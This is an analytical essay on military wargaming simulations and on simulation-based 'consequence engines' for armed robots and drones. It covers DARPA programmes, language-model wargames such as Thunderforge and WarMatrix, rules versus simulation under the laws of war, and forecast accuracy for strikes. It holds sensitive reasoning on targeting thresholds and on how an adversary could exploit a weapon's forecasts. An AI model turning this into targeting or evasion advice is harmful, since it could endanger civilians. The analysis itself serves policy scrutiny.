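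According to AFCEA, a military electronics association, an officer would begin by sketching a plan on a screen and describing it aloud, and a program called Commander's Associate would interpret the sketch. A simulator called Blitzkrieg would then play the sides' options against one another, producing a branching graph of possible futures. Such a graph grows quickly. If two sides each have three options at every decision point, there are 9 futures after one decision point and 6,561 after four.

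A third program, Crystal Ball, was supposed to keep the graph manageable once the operation began. According to DARPA's description, quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid*, it would take in reports from the Army's command systems, update the likelihood of each future, and prune parts of the graph. It would also point out approaching decisions and any futures for which the commander needed more options.

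The corridor robot updated its predictions in a similar way, but Crystal Ball's task was harder because it relied on reports, which in a battle are often late or wrong. It could also choose only among the futures in the graph. If the enemy did something that neither the officers nor the software had predicted, the reports might show that the plan was failing, but the graph would not contain the true future.

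DARPA acknowledged that commanders in the field generally did not want plans made by a machine, but intended to fund research on such plans anyway. The programme ended long ago. There is no public record of the Army fielding the complete system, or of anyone comparing Crystal Ball's forecasts with what happened in a real operation.

### Planning and wargaming with language models

Recent programmes have mostly returned to planning before a battle, and use language models to speed it up. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale AI to lead a project called Thunderforge. Defense One (2025) reported that Thunderforge would combine language models with simulations and wargames played by software agents. Its users are planners at the US military's Indo-Pacific and European Commands, and its tasks include developing campaigns and allocating resources across a theatre of war.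 Indo-Pacific Command planned to use it in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*. Neither Thunderforge's simulation speed nor any test of its accuracy is public.

GenWar, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, is for senior commanders, civilian leaders and analysts. Language models play advisers and enemy leaders, and translate a player's plain English into instructions for AFSIM, a government-owned simulation framework that calculates the results with physics-based models. The laboratory suggests that users could run hundreds of wargames in a few days and look for patterns in the results (Johns Hopkins APL, 2025).

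The laboratory does not present these games as forecasts. Kevin Mather, who leads the project, told Army Times (*New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming*, 2025) that "we won't remotely claim" the AI players make optimal decisions. He described the output as "70% to 80% solutions" that speed up human learning but are not the answer. The percentages are a figure of speech, not test results. In the same article, Benjamin Jensen, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says nobody has sufficiently tested most commonly used models on strategy and statecraft.

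The US Air Force's WarMatrix also uses AFSIM. It grew out of a plan for much faster wargames, though reports differ on how fast. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI* describes a November 2025 request to industry for up to 10,000 simulations per decision, with an AI agent for every entity in the game. C4ISRNET's *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (2026) gives the figure as 10,000 times faster than real time, or less than nine seconds for a day of war.

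The first game went more slowly because people were playing it. In March 2026, more than 150 participants spent two weeks on just over six moves, each covering 24 hours of war, according to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026). The Air Force says that physics-based simulation kept the outcomes realistic and that human judgment remained central. A later Air Force briefing, *WarMatrix*, reports that the system cut the time needed to develop wargames and operational plans by 70 to 80%, but gives no figure for how often the simulated outcomes are right.

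An AI player adds another source of error, because its behaviour may not resemble a real commander's. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They answer the question in their title with "We don't know." If nobody can tell whether an escalation comes from the scenario or the model, it is hard to use the game to predict what a government would do.

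*Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) argues that even a language model that mirrored human decision-making would not capture how weird people are. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports plans to have US Marines and others fight an AI opponent in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Such a contest can show whether an AI plays well, but an AI that beats the Marines might still poorly predict what a human enemy would do, because the enemy could play worse or just differently.

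### The base of sand

Better players and faster computers do not improve the data inside a combat model. Paul Davis of RAND and Donald Blumenthal, a consultant to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, made this criticism in the DARPA-sponsored paper *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991). They argued that the Pentagon was fascinated by graphics and networks and took too little interest in whether its models were right. They had built such models themselves, and they considered the Pentagon's approach "fatally flawed".

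Little money went into collecting evidence about combat, they write, and military organisations often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one or agreed with a senior officer's impressions. They give several examples of the results:

- Some detailed models predicted casualty rates far higher than any in history.
- In many wargames officers "learned" that an attack fails without a big advantage in numbers, because the models gave too little credit to surprise and manoeuvre.
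- When NATO asked in 1989 how few divisions could defend its front, the estimates ranged from 15 to 45, and the analysts did not at first discuss the uncertainty.
- In November 1990, as the United States considered attacking Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most analysts' models dealt almost entirely with defence.

The main difficulty in forecasting a battle is getting the information a model needs. Davis and Blumenthal point out that the raw ratio of forces has historically had no relationship to who wins. The outcomes make sense once a model includes terrain, preparation, training and organisation, but the values of some of these variables may be unknown until the battle is over. The models are therefore sometimes better at describing a past battle than at predicting the next one.

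Similar complaints predate their paper and have continued since. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) quotes a 1975 RAND study by John Stockfisch, who wanted a major shift of talent from building models to empirical work. Three modellers, Jonathan Alt, Christopher Morey and Larry Larimer, published a partial rebuttal of the institute's article in a military operations research journal in 2018.

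Some modellers have responded to the problem by basing their calculations on physics, as AFSIM does. This helps predict how far a radar can detect targets or whether a missile can reach a ship, which engineers can test. It helps much less in predicting whether a frightened unit will hold its position. In November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said that the fog of war is "not something we really know how to incorporate", even for US forces. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that Niewood hopes AI personas of commanders and operators might help. Modellers would also need to test those personas against real commanders.

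Another response is to run the simulation thousands of times with different random events. This shows how much luck could change the result, but it does not reveal a mistake that all the runs share. For example, if the model gives a missile twice its real chance of hitting, every run will contain that error.

The outcome of a large wargame is even harder to check, because the war usually doesn't happen. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, 2026) describes a US Naval War College game with over 700 participants, and says advanced simulation made the combat results more accurate. That may be true of individual engagements, which can be compared with weapons tests, but there is no real campaign to compare with the game as a whole.

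Davis and Blumenthal wanted people to lower their expectations of combat models, treating them less as "answer machines" and more as a way to organise knowledge and explore possibilities. They also doubted that "validation" was the right word for testing such a model, because it suggests more certainty than the subject allows.

### Exploring, ranking and predicting

How much a simulation's errors matter depends on what it is used for. A planner exploring possibilities can tolerate many errors. If one of GenWar's games turns up an enemy move that nobody had considered, the planners can examine the move themselves, so the game is useful even if its casualty figures are badly wrong.

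Ranking plans requires more accuracy, but only in the differences between them. If a model predicts 10 civilian deaths from one plan and 20 from another, and the true figures would be 30 and 60, it still ranks the less harmful plan first. Ranking fails when the errors favour one kind of plan. The models that gave too little weight to surprise and manoeuvre would have given almost any plan to attack too low a score.

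A consequence engine also ranks actions, but by predicting what each one will do to the particular people nearby, and it may have to reject them all. Errors that don't change the ranking then become dangerous, because they can lead the engine to approve an action it should reject. With a limit of 15 deaths, the model in the example would approve the first plan, which would kill 30 people.

RAID came closest to this task because it predicted the movements of individual teams over the next few minutes. However, it predicted the enemy's actions and did not predict how a shot would affect the people around the target. The newer systems work on a much larger scale. WarMatrix's first game advanced a day at a time, and a forecast on that scale could be right about the whole campaign without including the taxi near Arkin's convoy.

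## Whether simulation represents a situation better than rules

Nobody has compared the decisions of a rule-based machine and a simulating one in the same situations. The corridor test came closest, but its reactive controller had much less information than the engine. The other groups tested their designs on scenes they chose themselves. The table therefore shows what each machine stored about its surroundings and how it went wrong, but not which approach works better.

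| Machine | What it represents | Who or what supplies this | How it ranks outcomes | Tests | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at the hole | Positions, movement, one hazard | Designers, motion capture | The person's danger first, then its own | Small arena, one or two proxies | Switches between two people and saves neither |
| Corridor robot | Positions, movement, the neighbours' control code | Designers, motion capture | Progress to the goal, minus a penalty for danger | 54 pairs of real crossings | Moves slowly, and gets too close when predictions are wrong |
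| NAO with a single score | Positions, a guessed destination, orders | Designers, overhead cameras | One formula | Four experiments of five trials | Can obey an order when it should rescue |
| NAO with ordered rules | The same facts, as separate measures | Designers, overhead cameras | Rules in a fixed order | Five trials and a formal proof | Follows its rules correctly on a wrong prediction |
| Ethical governor | True-or-false statements, circles of blast damage | Lawyers, commanders, perception software | Legal tests, then least civilian harm | Invented scenes in a simulator | Misses any fact that has no statement |
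| V-JEPA 2 | Unlabelled numbers that summarise an image | Video and robot recordings | Closeness to a goal photograph | Ten trials per task in each of two laboratories | Drops or misses objects, and gives harm no score |
| RAID | Teams, weapons, buildings, inferred goals | Databases and reports | Each side's best moves against the other's | Wargames against a human staff | Can beat the staff and still be far from the truth |

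### The case for simulation

The philosopher Waskan (2010), in *Applications of an Implementation Story for Non-sentential Models*, describes a room with a doorway, a bucket and a ball. If you put the bucket over the ball and slide the bucket through the doorway, the ball goes too. A program that works only from rules needs a rule for this, another for throwing the ball out of the bucket, and so on for everything you might do. Each rule also needs exceptions. For example, the ball stays behind if it is glued to the floor or the bucket has a large hole in its side.

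With a scale model of a room, you could find out what happens to a ball under a bucket by moving the bucket and looking. Waskan argues that a computer simulation works the same way. Its programmer has to write down how surfaces collide and how things fall, but not what happens to the ball, because running the model produces that result.

The best argument for a consequence engine is that simulation can represent a situation better than rules can, because harm often comes from several ordinary things happening together. Suppose a blast blocks a road and a lorry swerves round the rubble towards a bus queue. A rule-writer would probably not have listed that combination, but a simulator that contains the road, the lorry and the queue could produce it. The advantage is smaller where one general rule, such as "Do not attack hospitals", covers many cases.

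Simulation also shows the harm a robot would cause by doing nothing, as long as doing nothing is one of its candidate actions. Bremner and colleagues point out that a layer that can only veto actions can evaluate only those the controller proposes. Arkin's governor does not predict what will happen if it refuses an attack, so it cannot detect when a refusal would leave a village undefended.

The third advantage of simulation is that it can compare alternatives. A rule that permits or forbids actions doesn't rank the permitted ones, and two permitted attacks may kill very different numbers of people. Arkin's governor is mostly rules, but it still had to estimate casualties to choose between release positions.

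### The case for rules

A scale model of a battlefield can show where a soldier is standing, but Waskan says such a model can hardly represent, by itself, an abstract property such as being a war criminal. The same is true of having surrendered or being covered by a ceasefire that began at noon. An engineer can label a simulated soldier "surrendered", but the label doesn't affect how he moves or where a blast reaches, so it matters only if a rule refers to it.

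A sentence can also state one fact and leave everything else unspecified. If a commander learns that a family is somewhere in a building, a rule can forbid attacking the building straight away. A simulator has to put the family in a particular room before it can run. It can run many times with the family in different rooms, but then somebody has to decide how likely each room is.

Rights are similarly hard to express as predicted outcomes. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* gives the example of a robot that helps a smoker at home. If the robot acted on a forecast of the person's health, it would hide the cigarettes. But people are generally entitled to smoke in their own homes, so the robot should check that the smoker understands the risks and then leave them alone.

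Some prohibitions apply regardless of what a simulator predicts. Suppose it predicts that executing one prisoner would frighten the enemy into retreating and save ten lives. An evaluation function that counted lives would rank the execution above sparing the prisoner, but the law forbids it. The prohibition also protects the prisoner if the forecast is wrong, and learned world models often predict success for actions that fail.

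Bremner and colleagues describe a robot, built by Selmer Bringsjord's group, that faces a conflict of this kind. The robot, a NAO, guards a prisoner of war, who attacks it. It can retaliate, which would satisfy its goal of defending itself, or hold back. Bringsjord's group expressed the robot's obligations in formal logic and argued that the ethical reasoning has to be part of the robot's underlying software, so that it can detect when a module for self-defence conflicts with one for looking after detainees.

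People can also audit rules in advance, as a military lawyer could do with the governor's rules. But a rule such as "do not attack civilians" can be hard to apply even though it is easy to read.

### The frame problem

Rules about actions have a further difficulty, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 and named the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules:

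- After you paint an object, it has the new colour.
- After you move an object, it has the new position.

Suppose a red object is in the house, and you paint it blue and then move it to the garden. A person would conclude that the object in the garden is blue, but a program that reasons by ordinary logic from one rule for painting and one for moving can conclude only that the object is in the garden. Neither rule excludes the possibility that moving the object changed its colour.

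The programmer therefore has to add statements about what does not change, called frame axioms. For example, moving an object does not change its colour, and painting it does not change its position. With *M* actions and *N* properties, the program needs almost *M* × *N* of these axioms. A robot with 50 actions and 200 properties would need nearly 10,000.

The obvious remedy is to assume that everything stays the same unless there is evidence to the contrary. This assumption has endless exceptions. For example, moving an object usually leaves its colour unchanged, but not if you move it into a pot of paint. Ordinary logic cannot express an assumption with such exceptions, because adding a statement never cancels an earlier conclusion. Researchers have since developed logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn, and according to the Encyclopedia, the technical problem is more or less solved.

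The assumption that things stay as they are suits some actions better than others. The Encyclopedia contrasts painting an object, which leaves most of a room unchanged, with detonating a bomb, which does not. A weapon's effects are therefore among the worst cases for a program that relies on this assumption.

Philosophers took the name "frame problem" for a broader problem. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* illustrates it with three imaginary robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has that information but does not work out that pulling the wagon out will also bring the bomb.

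The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as the robot is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. The next robot, R2D1, can tell relevant side effects from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, listing thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore, until the bomb explodes again.

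Dennett concludes that a robot has to ignore most of what it knows without first examining it. More knowledge would not help, because even with the correct probability of every effect of its actions, R1D1 would still have to find the effect that involved the bomb.

### What simulation solves and what it leaves

A simulator would have saved R1. If the model contains the wagon, the battery and the bomb, with their weights and the friction between them, then pulling the simulated wagon out brings the simulated bomb out too, without anyone having to write a rule about bombs on wagons. The walls keep their colour because nothing in the simulation changes it, and the robot spends no time proving this. Simulation is therefore a good way to update whatever is in the model.

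But the model has to include the bomb. If the designers included only the wagon and the battery, the simulated rescue would succeed every time and the real one would destroy the robot. They could include everything in the room, but that would slow the simulation down, and the robot has to act before the bomb explodes. The difficulty that stopped R2D1 therefore arises earlier, when somebody decides what to simulate.

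What belongs in the model also depends on the task. The Encyclopedia's example is a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The relevant result is that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that it has uncovered part of the shelf if it is cleaning. A simulator that treated cups as solid blocks would be good enough for cleaning but useless for making tea.

The Bristol designers decided which objects the simulation should include, which was easy in a bare arena. A robot making that decision itself would have to simulate the scene with an object included to find out whether the object matters. Doing this for every object takes more computing than including them all in one simulation.

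Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose that people avoid the paradox by building the model while they simulate. Their program starts with almost nothing, such as a falling ball and the floor. It simulates one step, checks the part of the scene just ahead of the ball, and adds any obstacle it finds there. It gradually drops obstacles it no longer uses.

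The researchers tested the idea partly on earlier experiments in which people planned a route through a maze. The obstacles stayed hidden until the participant moved the mouse over them, which let the researchers record which ones people looked at. In two experiments, the program's predictions had correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 with what people did. The correlations were 0.65 and 0.74 for a rival model, which assumes that people use the best possible simplified picture of the maze. In randomly generated mazes, the new program also represented fewer objects on average than the rival.

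The corridor robot's attention area worked on a similar principle, since the engine skipped whatever was too far away to matter. Both depend on conditions that Chen and colleagues state for their tasks: objects affect each other only when close together, and the whole scene stays in view. Neither condition holds in combat, where a sniper can shoot someone half a kilometre away and soldiers hide. Simulating only the area just ahead of a vehicle would also not reveal that a ceasefire was in force.

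Another option is to give the robot a stock of typical situations, each with a list of what to include. Dennett discusses designs of this kind from the 1970s and says they behave well as long as the world fits their stereotypes but recover badly when it does not. In combat, the enemy has a strong reason to create situations that do not fit the stereotypes.

AI models trained on text and images now judge relevance much better than Dennett's robots did. They would normally mention the bomb as soon as they were told about the wagon, although nobody wrote them a rule for doing so. A designer could use such a model to decide what the simulator should contain. This might work well most of the time, but it would add another step that no proof covers, and an omission at that step would affect every candidate action equally.

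### Whether people think by simulating

Vanderelst and Winfield's main argument for simulation was that people think this way. The evidence is more mixed than they suggest.

In 2013, Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum published the best-known experiments in favour of simulation. They showed people towers of blocks on a screen and asked whether each tower would fall, and in which direction. In another test, people saw towers of red and green blocks on a table and judged whether more red or green blocks would fall off if something struck the table at a given point. People's answers were consistent with those of a program that ran a physics simulation many times, with small random errors in the positions of the blocks. The researchers proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", similar to the software that moves objects in a video game.

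Davis and Marcus (2015), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, reply that simulation is at most a small part of how people reason about physical things. (Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, is not the Paul Davis who criticised the Pentagon's combat models.) Several of their examples also apply to robots:

- If an eel is in a closed tank, you can be sure it will stay there without knowing how eels swim. A simulator would have to try out a huge number of ways to swim, whereas the rule "things in a closed container stay in it" gives the answer at once.
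- If you simulate a baseball from a rough estimate of its speed and angle, you will predict that it probably won't end up near the batter. You would do better to rely on what you know about the pitcher's accuracy and the state of the game.
- A pendulum's weight can be a point, a solid object or an elastic one, and its string can be taut, tangled or about to snap. Somebody has to choose the right simplification before the simulation starts, and no general method for choosing exists.
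- A bridegroom thinks of telling a risqué joke, pictures the bride's horrified face, and decides against it. He must already have worked out that she would be horrified, or he could not have pictured it.

Davis and Marcus also point to people's mistakes. When researchers asked people to draw the path of a pendulum's weight after someone cuts the string, the drawings were often badly wrong. People did much better when asked to place a bucket to catch the weight. Davis and Marcus take this as evidence that people use correct physics only some of the time. But Ullman (2026), in *Intuitive Physics*, uses the same study to argue that most of the apparent mistakes disappear when the scene is realistic and moving.

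According to Ullman, psychologists have still not reached a strong consensus. Some now think people combine simulation with rough rules, such as judging that a tower will fall because it is tall.

A robot does not have to think as people do, so this dispute cannot settle how to build one. Davis and Marcus's practical argument matters more. They accept that simulation works well for prediction when the information is complete, the underlying theory is good, and the distances and times are moderate. The experiment with the hole met all these conditions. An armed robot could meet them when calculating how far a blast will reach, but not when predicting what frightened people will do in a street it can only partly see.

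### A person running towards a guarded post

Suppose an armed robot guards the gate of a military post. Somebody 60 m away is running straight towards it at 5 m per second and will arrive in 12 seconds. The runner may be a civilian seeking shelter from gunfire or an attacker with explosives under a coat.

A simulator that extends the runner's current movement predicts that a civilian and an attacker would both reach the gate in 12 seconds. What happens next depends on why the runner came. The engine can simulate a civilian stopping to ask for help and an attacker setting off a bomb, but the runner's path is not enough to determine which simulation is correct.

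Simulation can help identify people when different intentions lead to different movements. For example, if a guard moved along the fence, an attacker might follow the guard, while a civilian would keep heading for the gate. The robot could compare both predictions with what the person does. This fails when the two paths are the same, and an attacker who knows about the method can copy a civilian's path.

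The engine could instead act on a probability. Let *p* be the probability that the runner is an attacker, and suppose an attacker who reaches the gate will kill four guards. The expected number of deaths, leaving out the attacker's, is 1 − *p* civilians if the robot shoots and 4*p* guards if it holds its fire. An engine that minimises this number will shoot whenever 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 20%.

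The engine shoots when there is a 25% chance that the runner is an attacker, although the runner is then three times as likely to be a civilian. With nine guards at the gate, it would shoot at any chance above 10%. The more soldiers there are to protect, the less evidence the engine needs before it shoots someone who may be a civilian.

Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. It does not specify how much doubt is enough, but the answer does not depend on the number of guards. A count of expected deaths leaves out this presumption, which a rule can express directly.

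Rules do not identify the runner either. "Shoot anyone who comes within 20 m of the gate" is easy to apply, but a robot following it would kill a civilian as readily as an attacker. "Shoot only attackers" is a much better rule, but the robot cannot apply it without knowing whether the runner is an attacker. Someone or something has to work that out from other evidence, such as whether there is shooting behind the runner or whether other people are running too.

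Surrender raises the same difficulty. Under the Protocol, a soldier who is only retreating is still a lawful target, but one who clearly shows an intention to surrender is not. A retreating soldier who raises his hands to surrender therefore gains legal protection, even though his simulated path hardly changes.

Simulation is more useful for finding alternatives to shooting. Suppose the gate has a barrier that takes 5 seconds to close. At 5 m per second, the runner covers 25 m in that time, so the robot can wait until the runner is 25 m away before it starts closing the barrier. That gives it 7 seconds to shout a warning and get a better look. Closing the barrier would stop an attacker and would not kill a civilian. It might leave a civilian outside under fire, but the engine will predict this only if its model includes the gunfire.

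### Matching legal duties to methods

Distinction depends mainly on classification and the other two duties more on forecasts, but each contains some of both.

| Duty | What the attacker has to classify | What the attacker has to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether a person is a civilian, a fighter, or someone who has surrendered | Whether the enemy will use an object for military purposes |
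| Proportionality | Which of the people nearby are civilians | How many civilians the attack will harm, and what military advantage it will bring |
| Precaution | Whether the target is what the attacker believes it to be | Which weapon, time and direction will harm the fewest civilians, and whether a warning would help |

Distinction can involve a forecast because, under the Protocol, an object's intended future use can make it a military objective. A school that troops are about to occupy, for example, can be a military objective before they arrive. Predicting that use means predicting the enemy's plans, so a simulation of movement would add little.

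Misclassifying people makes the forecast used to judge proportionality wrong. Suppose six civilians are near a target and the simulator correctly predicts that an attack would kill all of them. If the robot's perception software has labelled four of them as fighters, the engine will count two civilian deaths instead of six.

The military advantage, the other half of the comparison, also has to be forecast. This is usually harder than forecasting casualties, because the advantage of destroying a convoy depends on how the rest of the battle goes. Neither simulation nor a set of rules can determine on its own whether the civilian harm is excessive compared with that advantage.

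Precaution fits simulation best, because it requires comparing the feasible options by the harm they would do, which is close to what a consequence engine does. An engine could have waited to see whether the taxi near Arkin's convoy drove away. It could also repeat the forecast until the weapon was released and call off the attack if someone entered the area. The duty to verify the target still depends on classification, which simulating attacks does not replace.

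### Combining the two

The sensible design is therefore a hybrid. Rules about status first remove the forbidden actions, a simulator predicts the results of the others, and a second set of rules ranks them. The verified NAO already had the last two parts, and Arkin's governor had a simple version of all three. At the guarded post, a rule could forbid shooting until the robot was, say, 95% sure that the runner was an attacker. If the robot was 25% sure, the engine would compare only shouting, closing the barrier and waiting.

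A prohibition sometimes has a worse predicted outcome than the act it forbids, and people who want the prohibition have to accept that. For example, if the barrier was broken and a warning had no effect, holding fire at 25% would lead to one expected death, compared with 0.75 from firing. Commanders would also have to choose the 95% threshold themselves, since the law provides no figure. If they set it too high, the guards would be undefended against an attacker whom any soldier would have recognised.

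A hybrid also has the weaknesses of its parts. If the perception software is 99% sure that a civilian is an attacker, the rule about status lets the robot shoot. If the model doesn't include the gunfire, the engine recommends closing the barrier.

A robot that simulates outcomes still needs rules for judging them. Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that the way their layer combines its predictions into one value determines which ethical rules the robot follows. Bremner and colleagues kept the measures separate, but their method still assumes that people can express a code of ethics as numbers to compare. Their thresholds also matter ethically, because they note that a high threshold for the robot's distance from danger could make it more inclined to protect itself.

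Turning a prohibition from a separate rule into part of the score makes a large difference. Suppose a designer replaces the 95% rule with a penalty that counts shooting a civilian as 100 deaths. With four guards at the gate, the engine shoots only when *p* is above 96%, close to the rule's 95%. If the gate protects a barracks where an attacker could kill 40 soldiers, the same penalty lets the engine shoot at 72%, while the separate rule would still require 95%.

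## How accurate a simulation combat use would need

There is no agreed figure for how accurate a forecast must be before a robot may fire based on it. The closest thing to an official standard is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous weapon will function as anticipated but gives no number. A designer would therefore have to work out the required accuracy from what the simulation has to predict.

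*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes a weapon of this kind. The weapon would run many scenarios, weigh the protection of its own side against proportionality, and decide whether to fire. The paper's test case assumes the weapon can already recognise and track its target and has reliable scores for both protection and proportionality, although producing those scores would be most of the work in combat.

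An example with invented numbers shows why. A drone with a guided bomb finds a lorry full of ammunition parked in a town. The bomb takes 30 seconds to fall and endangers anyone within 50 m of where it lands. A house stands beside the lorry, a school is 60 m away, and people are walking in the street.

### People the drone cannot see

Suppose 30% of the houses in this town are occupied at this time of day, and the drone's sensors notice the occupants of a house 60% of the time. They notice nobody in the house beside the lorry. The probability that somebody is inside is then

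(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%

About 44 of every 300 simulation runs should therefore start with people in the house. An engine that simulated only the people it had detected would start all 300 with an empty house.

The 15% figure assumes that 30% of the houses were occupied, and that assumption did not come from a sensor. If refugees had moved in and 60% were occupied, the correct figure would be 38%. The Bristol robots never had to make such an estimate, because the motion-capture system tracked everyone in the arena.

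The drone also has to track the people it can see. If its estimates of a pedestrian's position and speed are off by 2 m and half a metre per second, its forecast of where the pedestrian will be when the bomb lands can be off by 17 m, even if the pedestrian walks in a straight line.

### What the weapon does

Weapon effects are the easiest part to get right, because engineers can test a bomb on a range. But the simulation has to include rare large misses as well as typical ones. Suppose half of the bombs land within 5 m of the aim point, and a nearby school is safe unless a bomb misses by more than 10 m in its direction. If the misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, one bomb in 16 lands more than 10 m away, and some of those will land toward the school.

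Test results also stop applying when conditions change. If the enemy jams the bomb's navigation and the typical miss doubles to 10 m, half of the bombs will miss by more than that. The directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of weapon failure.

The lorry adds another uncertainty, since its ammunition may explode too. Tests of the bomb do not measure how far that second explosion would reach, and the distance depends on the lorry's load, which the drone cannot see.

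### How people react

People who hear the drone may run indoors, run home past the lorry, or stop and look up. After the explosion, some will come to help the wounded. Even the best laboratory forecasts of where people would walk were off by about a metre. That error is enough to decide whether a bullet hits someone, but for this bomb it matters much less than whether a group of 20 people runs towards the lorry or away from it.

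Vanderelst and Winfield suggested that a robot's model of a person could predict emotions as well as movements. This would be useful in the town because frightened people move differently. However, the NAO's model did not include emotions, and there is little data for building one that does.

Researchers cannot stage a real attack to see which way people flee. They can run drills, but the volunteers know they are safe, as RAID's players did. Recordings of real attacks exist, but an overhead camera misses people indoors, and a bystander may start filming only after the first explosion. Armies also have reasons to keep their recordings secret. Even good data from one town might not apply to another, because people who have lived with shelling for months probably react differently from people hearing it for the first time.

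Soldiers train their reactions, which may make some of their behavior under fire easier to predict, but they also have more reason to vary it.

### An opponent who studies the forecast

A test can measure how often a forecast fails across a sample of situations. The result applies to later situations only if they resemble the sample, and an enemy can make sure that they don't. If the forecast fails in 1% of streets and the enemy works out which ones, it can park all its lorries in those streets, and the forecast would then fail far more often than the test suggested.

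The enemy can learn this without losing much by driving an empty lorry to different places and watching where the drone attacks. The enemy could also discover that the drone doesn't fire when people are close, and keep its lorries beside the school.

The directive addresses part of this problem. It requires confidence that weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures, and that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that behaves in unintended ways. Because the original tests did not cover the reprogrammed forecast, the directive also requires appropriate testing of later changes. This testing takes time, and the enemy keeps adapting while it is done.

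### How far ahead the forecast must reach

The corridor robot could correct a bad prediction half a second later. Once the drone has released a bomb it cannot steer away, the prediction has to be right for the whole 30 seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 m per second covers 45 m, so someone 90 m from the lorry could be inside the danger area when the bomb lands.

If the drone can divert the bomb to an empty field until 5 seconds before impact, it can keep updating its forecast until then. A pedestrian walks only 7.5 m in the remaining time. The ability to divert the bomb late might therefore help more than a better model of pedestrians, provided that the enemy cannot jam the command to divert it.

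The simulation still has to run past impact to predict harm that follows the explosion. One that stops there leaves out the people who run in to help while the ammunition is still exploding.

### Comparing actions takes less accuracy

Some errors cancel when the engine compares two ways of attacking, as they do when it compares rival battle plans. The engine can improve the comparison by simulating both attacks with the same people and the same random movements, so that any difference in the results comes from the attacks.

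The errors don't cancel when the engine compares attacking with holding fire. If its simulation leaves out the family in the house, it underestimates the harm from every attack but not the harm from waiting, so it may choose the safest attack when it should have held fire.

A moderately accurate simulator could help more with precaution than with proportionality, because proportionality depends on how much harm an action would cause, not just on how the possible actions rank by harm.

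### How many runs are enough

Since neither people nor bombs behave the same way every time, the engine has to simulate each action repeatedly with random variations. Suppose nobody comes to harm in any of *n* independent runs. If the simulation's true probability of harm is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find the 95% upper bound on *p* by setting this chance to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

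For 300 runs without harm, the bound on the chance of harm is about 1%. That bound is weak, because an army that made 1,000 attacks, each with a 1% chance of harming a civilian, would expect to harm civilians in ten of them.

The next table illustrates the computing this would take, assuming 30 candidate actions, a 60-second horizon and a new decision every half second. At 300 runs per action, the engine has to compute 30 × 300 × 60 = 540,000 simulated seconds in half a second, or 1,080,000 times real time. The laboratory simulator ran at about 600 times real time.

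| Runs per action, all without harm | 95% upper bound on the probability of harm | Simulated seconds per decision | Speed needed, compared with the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 54,000 | 180 times |
| 300 | 1% | 540,000 | 1,800 times |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5,400,000 | 18,000 times |

Splitting the runs among many processors could narrow the 1,800-fold gap. A drone circling a parked lorry could also take 30 seconds to decide instead of half a second, which alone would reduce the gap to 30-fold. However, a town is much harder to simulate than six small robots in a corridor, so each simulated second would take more computing.

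The engine needs more runs per action when it chooses among many actions. An action with a 1% chance of causing harm has about a 5% chance of causing none in 300 runs. If all 30 actions carried that risk, there would be a 78% chance that at least one looked harmless, and the engine would tend to choose that one. Reducing that 78% to 5% would take about 640 runs per action.

### Errors that more computing cannot remove

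More runs give a more precise estimate of what the model predicts but, as with the combat models, they do not reveal a mistake that every run shares.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters, and that an attack would then harm a civilian 40% of the time. Let *m* be the probability of harm when the model is right. The real risk is

0.95*m* + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.95*m* + 2%

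If 300,000 runs produce no harm, the upper bound on *m* falls to 0.001%, but the real risk is still about 2%.

Testers can find out how often the model is wrong only by comparing its forecasts with what happens. To show with 95% confidence that the forecast misses harm in fewer than 1% of attacks, they would need about 300 real or realistically staged attacks without such a miss, and these would have to resemble the attacks the drone will make later. *WorldOracle* used about as many recordings, but they showed household tasks, which are far easier to stage.

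### Validation for a stated use

A simulator therefore has to be validated for a stated use. One that correctly predicts a bomb's effects on a lorry in open country may be wrong about the same bomb's effects between houses. Its designers would have to state the weapon, kind of target, surroundings, weather and enemy countermeasures for which they had tested it.

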